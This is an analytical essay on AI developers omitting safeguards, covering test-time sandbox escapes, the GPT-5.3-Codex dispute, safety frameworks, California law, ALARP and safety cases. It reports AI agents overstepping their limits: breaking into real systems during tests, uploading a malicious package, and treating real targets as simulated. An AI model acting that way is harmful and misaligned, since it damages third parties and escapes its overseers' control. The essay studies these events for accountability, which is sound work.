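The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, began a set of cyber tests on 25 July 2026 with the filters off. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute found 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. The institute acknowledged that it had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, which may have contributed to these events.

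On 28 July the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour. So a tester can measure a model without filters and monitor it at the same time. The institute and OpenAI differed most clearly in how they responded to alerts. The institute stopped its tests, while OpenAI's on-call staff let theirs continue. Their monitoring differed less clearly, because the institute's tests had been running for three days before the detection, and OpenAI's own security tool had raised an alert two weeks before the breach.

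Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, told the models that they had no internet access, but it had misconfigured the test environment and left them connected. The fictional target in one exercise happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into that website.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes how Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not tried to hide what they did in these four cases.

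Neither company chose to connect these models to the internet, so the need to measure their abilities doesn't explain the missing isolation. If anything, that need should have made the testers more careful, because a model that treats its target as imaginary is less likely to hold back. Checking whether a test computer can reach an outside website takes a few seconds. On the public facts, these omissions look careless. They would look worse only with evidence that someone knew about the connection and started the test anyway.

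### Uber's disabled emergency brakes

Carmakers and software companies faced a similar question before AI developers did. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, came with an emergency braking system, but Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other.

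The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019. Uber's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own automatic braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

Uber was relying on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene, but she was looking at her phone. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and managers rarely reviewed the camera footage of operators. Radar interference was a real engineering reason to disable Volvo's automatic braking, but it didn't explain why Uber supervised the operator who was supposed to replace it so loosely. Uber later fixed the radar problem and kept Volvo's system on during automated driving.

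The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective supervision among the contributing factors. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. The operator was charged with negligent homicide and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. These decisions don't mean that Uber had been careful. A prosecutor needs much stronger proof than a safety investigator, and it was easier to identify the operator who failed to watch the road than whoever had decided that one operator was enough.

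### What state of mind the omissions support

The table gives the most that each omission seems to support without further documents. "Carelessness" means negligence in the ordinary civil sense.

| Omission | Does the stated reason explain it? | State of mind towards the harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's filters | Yes | No fault shown by this alone |
| OpenAI's product instructions | Partly | Carelessness, if nobody checked whether they would change the score |
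| OpenAI's reasoning monitor | No | Carelessness, or recklessness if someone who understood the danger refused to install it |
| Isolation in the Anthropic and Irregular tests | No | Carelessness |
| Uber's factory brakes | Partly | Carelessness in failing to make up for their absence |

None of these omissions is good evidence of purpose. OpenAI in particular had a reason beyond the obvious ones not to want the break-in. It ruined the test, because a model that steals the answer to a hacking task hasn't shown that it can do the task.

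Knowledge would require somebody at OpenAI to have been practically certain that the agents would attack an outside company, and the warnings before July don't show that anyone was. Wilful blindness also seems unlikely, since nothing public suggests that anybody avoided installing a reasoning monitor for fear of what it would reveal.

Recklessness is a serious possibility because OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, two days after its responders found the administrator-level compromise. A different team had seen forbidden internet access in May. OpenAI spent those two days in July fixing what it had found, which is some evidence that it took the danger seriously. If the person who approved the restart thought the fixes had solved the problem, they made a mistake, perhaps a careless one. If they knew the agents had reached the internet before and doubted the fixes would hold, they consciously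 took a risk with other people's computers.

OpenAI's guidelines requiring a written argument that a training run is safe came only in September, so there may be no single document recording what the person thought. California could try to combine what the responders, the May team and the managers each knew. That might establish that OpenAI had the information, but a company can't consciously disregard a warning that never reached anyone with the power to stop the test.

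## Safeguards a company promised and did not use

Suppose the companion chatbot firm had announced in January that its app would detect signs of self-harm and show a helpline number. In June, testers find that it does neither. The announcement doesn't make the app more dangerous, but it leaves a critic with less to prove about what the firm intended.

The announcement is good evidence for the third premise of the argument from omission, that the developer knew of the harm and the remedy. It also supports the second premise, because a firm that promises a detector presumably believes it can build one that works. It supports the fifth by ruling out the possibility that nobody had thought of a detector, which is the innocent explanation that is hardest to check.

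Suppose, using invented figures, that among firms that have publicly promised a detector, 40% of those that accept the harm lack one, compared with 8% of those that don't accept it. A missing detector would then have a likelihood ratio of 5, compared with 1.5 in the earlier example, and would raise the probability that the firm accepted the harm from 5% to about 21%.

A promise also affects what other people expect. A parent might choose this app over a rival because of the announcement, or check on a teenager less often. That parent could complain of being misled even if nobody got hurt.

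The announcement is weaker evidence for the fourth premise, that someone with authority chose to do without the safeguard, because the press office may have announced a feature that the engineers never got around to building. The announcement is also weak evidence that the safeguard was feasible if nobody has built it yet. Safety frameworks contain many such promises, since they largely describe what a developer will do once its models become more dangerous.

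### What five developers promise

In version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An outsider would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken this promise. An early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found it very unclear what level of assurance the safeguards against misuse had to provide.

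Until that version appeared, OpenAI had made a simpler promise not to release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said it dropped the "low" and "medium" labels because they had played no practical part in its work. The old rule applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the change may have mattered less than it seems.

In 2026 OpenAI first had to apply its promise to halt development of "Critical" models until it had specified suitable safeguards. In August it suspected that a new model, Astra, had reached that level in cybersecurity, and *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI, confirmed this on 1 September. According to Constantin, OpenAI paused work on Astra and also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. But from 7 August new monitoring covered all use of Astra with tools,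 which suggests some use continued. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on what it meant by "development".

Anthropic gave up a stronger promise in the rewritten policy it announced on 24 February (Anthropic, 2026). The old policy required protections for each level of capability, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes a commitment to pause development. In the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it declines to commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

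Anthropic still promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. It will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. When a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises either to keep using it or to report noteworthy changes. An outsider who finds one of these safeguards missing therefore also needs to check whether Anthropic has disclosed the change or still has time to do so in its next report.

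Google DeepMind promises a new evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such policies. xAI's unusually precise framework of August 2025 bars the company from deploying a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test.

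In February 2025 Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached its highest risk threshold if it could not reduce the danger. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses nine AI companies twice a year, later found that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

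### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework lets it lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Under a less conspicuous passage, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose whenever it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A careless rival could therefore lead the group to judge weaker safeguards sufficient without OpenAI formally using the exception. An outsider might still learn of this from the reasoning OpenAI publishes for major releases.

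Anthropic commits to a delay in two situations that depend on its rivals. If it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If all its close competitors have strong safety measures, it will wait until it can match them. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic says it rewrote the policy to prepare for. The company also makes a much weaker promise to strongly consider pausing in other cases.

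Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that it might not adopt its own protocols unless other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's 2025 thresholds counted only harm that a model would "uniquely" enable, so a rival's release could make Meta's model count as less dangerous.

### Who can grant an exception

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee can accept any remaining risk. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the risk report and the plans that follow from it. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must also approve the report. This extra check is sensible because a company under competitive pressure is most likely to use that excuse.

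At Google, an internal governance body decides whether the argument for a model's safety is adequate, and Meta's 2025 policy gave the release decision to a leadership team.

A company can also avoid a formal exception by deciding that its rule doesn't apply. Gallagher reports that a week after publishing its limit on lying, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not cover a model designed for coding. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether its framework covers a model when this is unclear, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about what its policy means.

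### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a new model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having High cybersecurity capability, as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that the model was that capable. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards its own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). These safeguards protect against misalignment, in which a model works against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research.

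The argument is about one row of a table in the framework. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning extensive use inside OpenAI, without further conditions. The neighbouring column, on risks, includes a danger that arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

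OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had meant this condition to apply to the safeguards too. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it. Because OpenAI had no evidence that the model had long-range autonomy, it concluded that the framework did not require the safeguards.

Other parts of the framework give OpenAI's reading some support. They direct staff to identify how a harm could occur and choose safeguards to match, so requiring protection against a danger that can't arise would make little sense. But a second table already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has both long-range autonomy and High capabilities in any category, so the separate requirement for cybersecurity adds very little if OpenAI's reading is right.

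OpenAI could also have tried to meet the requirement without adding controls, by arguing that the model was too limited to cause severe harm by itself. The framework allows this argument if tests of long-range autonomy support it. But OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests of this kind and relied on substitutes. It also reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had seen the model produce new results after tens of hours of work on difficult cyber tasks. That is well short of running an attack without direction, but it makes it harder to confidently deny that the model is autonomous.

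OpenAI had been monitoring its internal coding agents for five months. But it reviewed their activity after the fact, and it wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use. If the Midas Project has read the table correctly, that admission nearly proves that the promised safeguard was missing.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with the law and that its Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the judgement about autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

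The Midas Project seems to have the better reading of the table, but that doesn't establish what OpenAI's staff believed. Drafts from April 2025 would help. If staff discussed limiting the requirement to autonomous models and then wrote it badly, OpenAI made a drafting mistake. It would look much worse if the limit first appeared in a January 2026 email about how to keep the launch on schedule.

California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no court or regulator has publicly settled the matter. Fortune (2026) reported in July that, after the Hugging Face break-in, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the model that escaped was not being monitored because the company had underestimated what it could do. This explanation is plausible and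 points to carelessness. But critics had warned five months earlier that OpenAI couldn't measure autonomy reliably, which makes the underestimate harder to excuse.

### Deception, a change of mind or unclear wording

A company that breaks a promise may never have meant to keep it. To prove that, a critic needs evidence from the time of the promise, such as a message saying that the announcement was only for show. A budget with no money for the safeguard would be weaker evidence. California's Supreme Court held in *Tenzer v. Superscope* (1985) that breaking a promise doesn't by itself prove that the promisor never intended to keep it. *Grokster* similarly limits what a missing filter can prove.

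xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week after making its promise, which is suspicious because little is likely to have changed in that time. xAI may have known that the model would exceed the promised limit, or may not have checked. It may also have intended all along to exempt coding models and failed to say so. Gallagher objects to such an exemption because coding models often act on their own, and a model that does so may need the limit more than a chatbot does.

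Anthropic's retreat from its commitment to pause looks more like a change of mind. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. The company published its reasons with the new policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called openly breaking the commitments more honest than silently breaking them later.

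That is fair, but openness doesn't help people who have already relied on the promise. In a discussion titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests some staff encouraged outsiders to treat the policy as a firm commitment.

The timing of a change is also informative. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it applied that standard to a model for the first time. Anthropic said the dangers did not warrant protection against these insiders. That may be correct, but the change would have attracted less suspicion if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

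Unclear wording can make an honest developer look dishonest or a dishonest one look honest. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a version of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that Google first said its evaluations of the older model still applied, then added that it had carried out further safety tests. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, the Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. The jump in the score looks like a "material increase in performance", but Google never said how large an increase had to be to count.

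### Where the law enforces promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer can violate that duty without meaning to. State of mind does matter under the law's ban on misleading statements about compliance, which exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If the Attorney General challenged OpenAI's statements about GPT-5.3-Codex, the company would presumably rely on that exemption.

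The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For OpenAI, which Gallagher says is valued at $730 billion, that is comparable to a $1 fine for a person with $730,000. The state also may not learn of the consequences of a broken promise. KQED reports that developers must notify the state only of incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

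Companies can also limit which of their promises the law covers. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, with no binding safeguards. OpenAI published a legal framework in May 2026, and OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as including practices that go beyond legal requirements. The disputed row about misalignment is in the *Preparedness Framework*, but in the legal framework OpenAI promises more generally to reduce risks to acceptable levels. So a claim under SB 53 would probably be harder to make if the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute happened again.

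New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. It is due to take effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires signatories that develop the most capable models to have a safety framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. OpenAI calls its legal framework a public summary of the document it keeps under the code, so European officials may be able to enforce promises that outsiders can't read.

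Unfair competition law can cover almost any public statement, including an advertisement or a blog post. In California, a claimant who alleges deception must show that the statement was likely to mislead the public, but not that the company intended to mislead. The state is using this law to challenge OpenAI's assurances about its testing.

Four nonprofits, including Irreplaceable Education Fund (the first-named claimant), Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative, sued OpenAI and four other developers under the same law on 12 November 2026. They want a court order, not damages. Their complaint quotes the companies' leaders at length. For example, it cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". In early December the companies' formal answers were not yet due.

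Such remarks are strong evidence that the companies knew of the danger in general, but much weaker evidence about any particular safeguard. The nonprofits also allege that the companies know of no reliable way to control their systems. If so, the companies haven't omitted a safeguard that would have worked, and the real complaint is that they are building the systems at all.

The nonprofits must also show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, a private claimant under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023, California's Supreme Court let an organisation count staff time spent responding to a practice that threatened its mission as such a loss, so the nonprofits may be able to meet the requirement in the same way.

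### How often companies keep their promises

Nobody has a good overall figure for how often AI companies fail to use safeguards they promised. The most systematic attempt is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), in which Wang, Huang and colleagues used a detailed guide to score 16 companies on eight promises from 2023, based on what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

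A company that guarded its model files well but published nothing about it would also score zero. The study therefore can't distinguish a missing safeguard from an unannounced one, which is a serious weakness for the argument from omission.

The Midas Project's tracker examines individual cases more closely, but it looks for changes and violations, so it can't show how often companies keep their promises. Kept promises also get less attention. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one of its public goals on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in the company's reward programme combined. Anthropic judged the result itself. Gallagher cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that outside assessments of compliance are still limited.

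### Does punishing broken promises lead companies to promise less?

If a broken promise can become evidence of intent, lawyers have an obvious reason to advise companies to promise less. Anthropic's thin legal framework suggests that companies already think this way. If companies promise less, the public could lose useful commitments, and critics would lose a standard for judging developers.

But a company doesn't escape responsibility by promising nothing. If the companion chatbot firm had never mentioned a detector, the injured subscriber could still argue that the app was defective without one. A company that stays silent may also lose customers, because businesses and parents want to know what protection they are buying. If courts ignored broken promises, a careless firm could copy the most reassuring policy in the industry without legal consequence, and readers would learn nothing from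 it.

Courts and regulators can reduce the problem by treating a withdrawn promise differently from a secretly broken one. A developer that announces a change and its reasons well before a model needs the safeguard should get considerable credit. One that first claims on launch day that the promise was ambiguous should get less. A company could still withdraw every inconvenient promise in good time, which is why Gallagher wants minimum standards that companies don't write themselves. She compares this to accounting, where an independent board sets the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Dean Ball, a policy analyst she quotes, thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. He may be right about detailed technical rules, but a legislature could still require developers to announce, before releasing a model, that they are dropping a safeguard.

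## Safety cases, where the developer must justify what it left out

So far, a critic who finds a safeguard missing has had to work out why, although the developer holds most of the evidence. Regulators of nuclear power and some other dangerous industries make the company explain instead. Before it runs a plant, the company must produce a safety case that justifies leaving out any obvious precaution. The regulator can reject the case over an unexplained gap without deciding what anyone intended.

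### What goes into a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. A safety case for the companion chatbot might contain the following.

- Objective. The firm states how safe the app has to be, for example that it should leave no more than one preventable serious injury a year for every million subscribers.
- Argument. The firm sets out claims that would together establish the objective: the chatbot recognises when someone is in danger, it offers help, and the help works.
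- Evidence. The firm supports those claims with test results, chat logs and advice from clinicians.
- Scope. The firm says when the argument holds, perhaps only for adults who write in English to the current model.

The reader of a safety case assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Passing the usual tests isn't enough unless the developer can explain why the results mean the system is safe. The chatbot firm's argument would fail at its second step, because the testers' transcripts show that the app offers no help. The firm could install a detector or prove that some other layer does the same job. It could also try to show that the remaining risk meets the objective, but at the earlier figure of one preventable injury for every 100,000 subscribers, the risk would exceed the objective by a factor of ten. The argument would fail whether the gap was an oversight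 or a manager's choice.

A firm also has to decide which parts of the world its argument covers. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that if a designer draws this boundary too narrowly, the argument will leave out some risks. If the chatbot firm wrote a safety case for the language model alone, the firm wouldn't have to mention that the app has no helpline screen.

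Safety cases spread after industrial accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics argued that fixed design rules did not make companies think about the safety of the whole system. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

### When a precaution costs too much

British law has a test for whether a reason for leaving out a precaution is good enough. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks to workers and other people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Specialists usually say "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *ALARP "at a glance"*, published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, treats the two phrases as interchangeable outside formal legal documents.

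The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it had been reasonably practicable to secure an underground road, part of which gave way and killed a miner. Lord Justice Asquith described weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it. The employer could justify refusing the precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the burden of the precaution far outweighing the risk. HSE quotes the court as saying that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

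SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in a safety trade magazine, points out that neither the 1974 Act nor any clear line of cases defines the phrase. Much of the detail therefore comes from HSE's own practice.

HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance from its hazardous installations division, describes how inspectors consider what further measures a company could take, what each would cost and what harm it would prevent. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* covers sites such as refineries and large chemical works. Operators of the most dangerous sites must make their case in a written safety report. In effect, they must explain what more they could do and why they haven't done it.

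HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* describes what inspectors look for when a company rejects a safety measure because of its cost. The company should count only its own spending on a version that does the job, without expensive extras, and subtract any savings. It has to include all the harm the measure would prevent and show whether changing the main assumptions would change the result. It can't use the calculation to reject established good practice unless it has an alternative that is unequivocally at least as effective.

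### A detector that costs three times the harm it prevents

Suppose a self-harm detector would cost the chatbot firm £3 million a year and prevent £1 million of harm. HSE doesn't vet chatbots, but its method can be applied to this one.

An inspector would first ask whether detectors were already good practice. If nearly every comparable app had one, the firm would have to install one or prove it had something as good, and the ratio of 3 would hardly matter.

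If there was no settled practice, the inspector would have to decide whether 3 was grossly disproportionate. HSE says it has no formula for this, but its nuclear inspectors use rules of thumb from evidence HSE gave to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. The table applies them to the detector.

| Who is at risk | Highest acceptable ratio of cost to benefit | Most the firm would have to spend | Must it buy the detector? |
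|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Up to 3 | £3 million | Borderline |
| The public, at low risk | 2 | £2 million | Probably not |
| The public, at high risk | 10 | £10 million | Yes |

Subscribers are members of the public, so the answer depends on whether their risk is low or high. Most subscribers are in no danger, so the average risk seems low, at one preventable serious injury a year for every 100,000 people. But if all 20 injuries a year happen among 2,000 people in crisis, each of those people has a one in 100 chance of being injured that year. HSE tells companies to take account of the risk to individuals, so the higher figure seems fairer. On that basis, a ratio of 3 would not be gross disproportion, and the firm should buy the detector.

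The firm would have trouble even if the inspector accepted that the risk was low. HSE warns that some estimates in these calculations may be wrong by a factor of 3 or more. A ratio of 3 is only 1.5 times the limit of 2, so it would not be convincing unless the firm had already used very cautious figures. Without such figures, the ratio would have to be above 6.

The £1 million also depends heavily on how many deaths the firm assumes. HSE's checklist, in 2003 prices, values preventing a serious injury at £20,500, a permanently incapacitating one at £207,200 and a death at £1,336,800. Seventeen serious injuries and three incapacitating ones come to about £970,000. If one of the seventeen seriously injured people would have died instead, the total rises to about £2.3 million and the ratio falls to 1.3. The firm can't predict the number of deaths that precisely, and up-to-date prices would raise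 the value of the harm further.

When a factory calculates the cost of a safety measure, HSE lets it include continuing losses of production. The chatbot firm might claim that subscriptions lost because distressed people closed the app were a similar loss. An inspector might well reject this, but the firm would already have stated in writing that part of the £3 million was money it expected to earn from people in crisis.

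An American jury that weighed costs and benefits evenly in a design-defect case would probably excuse a firm for omitting a precaution that cost three times its benefit. The British test is stricter, but it doesn't require every precaution. HSE gives the example of a chemical plant with a one in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283. Even if the company had to spend up to 10 times the benefit, it might have to spend no more than about £93,000. If it had already followed good practice, it could lawfully refuse a £200,000 precaution while knowing what the explosion would do. It can therefore be proper to leave out a precaution deliberately, even with knowledge of the danger.

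### Looking for ways the argument could fail

Engineers who write safety cases sometimes list defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. A defeater can contradict a claim or undermine the evidence for it. The engineers then have to answer each one.

Suppose the chatbot firm retrains its model, which now offers a helpline number in 98% of tests, and argues that it doesn't need a detector. A sceptical engineer might write down these defeaters:

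1. Staff wrote the test messages, and people in crisis may write differently.
2. Each test was a single message, but safeguards can weaken in a long conversation, as OpenAI has acknowledged of ChatGPT.
3. If the model fails to respond to someone in danger, nothing else in the app will catch the failure.

The firm could answer the first two with better tests. The third makes the missing detector part of the argument, even if nobody had thought of one before. The firm can add a detector, show that the remaining failures are rare enough, or leave the defeater unanswered, which leaves a gap that a reviewer can see. In all three cases, it can no longer say that the idea of a detector never came up.

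The method works only if someone writes down the defeaters that are hard to answer. A team that wants its product approved may, without any dishonesty, list several that it can answer and miss the most important one.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked or overflowed and reached a very hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently drawn up the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, but it missed this danger.

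In the *Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. The people writing the safety case already believed the aircraft was safe, and the work became a paperwork exercise. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, supported the result without checking it properly.

BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that BAE's representatives had deliberately not told the customer how much was unfinished. This doesn't show that they knew the aircraft might catch fire. If they shared the general belief that it was safe, they may have thought they were hiding only late and untidy paperwork.

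The missed fire risk and the concealed hazards were both omissions, but Haddon-Cave found that only the concealment was deliberate. An outsider reading the finished safety case could not have told the two apart. Haddon-Cave recommended calling such documents "risk cases", to remind the people who write them to look for danger instead of collecting proof of safety.

### From aircraft to AI training runs

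Several researchers proposed safety cases for advanced AI in 2024, and Buhl and colleagues at GovAI gave one of the fuller early accounts. In their example, the developer must show that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event even if it tries.

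A developer that can prove this has little need to discuss missing safeguards, since the model would be safe enough without them. Once a model is more dangerous, the developer has to argue that its safeguards work or that the model won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. None of the four parts is a list of rejected safeguards. A missing safeguard matters if it breaks the argument, so a developer can leave out a cheap, useful filter without comment if the risk is already below the limit. The British test is more demanding because a company must consider further precautions even after its plant is fairly safe.

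A developer can cite its safety framework in a safety case, but Buhl and colleagues say it must also explain why following the framework makes this particular system safe. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) says developers should commit in their frameworks to writing safety cases at set stages and to choosing safeguards based on how convincing those cases are.

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It acknowledged that these documents would be hard to make as rigorous as the safety cases for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each more capable model is complex in new ways.

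According to 卜, the document must cover alignment training, isolation and monitoring, so if a run had no monitor, the omission would be obvious. The dissenter also gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if someone finds a weakness that might invalidate the argument. 卜 mentions no duty to list the safeguards a team rejected, but the dissenter can raise a missing one and make the team answer.

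These rules would only partly address what went wrong that summer. The safety document covers training runs, but the break-in happened during a test. The automatic pause for unanswered alerts would not have applied to the June alert, because on-call staff had looked at it and wrongly let the work continue.

A dissenter also has to feel free to dissent. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, after OpenAI fired them from its safety staff, where Wang had co-led the safety cases programme. They said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. The letter gives only their side of the dispute, but if they are right, a mild dissent would be poor evidence that a training run had no serious problems.

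Safety cases also face a scientific obstacle. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify, and that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Although an inspector can check whether a factory machine has a guard, a reviewer may have no reliable way to find out whether a model would behave well without a monitor.

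### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's nearest equivalent is its periodic risk report. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires each report to describe the safeguards in place on a particular date, discuss how well they work and assess the remaining risk. The company must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. Where relevant, it must say whether it meets the standards it recommends for the whole industry, which can reveal a missing safeguard. But it doesn't have to list the safeguards it considered and rejected.

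The second report, in August 2026, disclosed a serious gap. Anthropic's bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million contractor chats over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, says Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and retroactively raised its February assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons.

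By that account, nobody with authority over the risk assessment had chosen to leave the contractors unfiltered for so long. The February report was wrong because its writers were mistaken about Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic's disclosure of the mistake is some evidence of good faith, though readers can't tell what else it may have left out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the August report a moderately positive update, provided Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

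Outside reviewers can partly check a developer's justification. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. Anthropic planned changes, and METR (2026) published an updated review alongside the original. METR could find the argument inadequate without accusing anyone of hiding something.

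The August report raised a harder question about candour. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this to investors the same day. METR had access to a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

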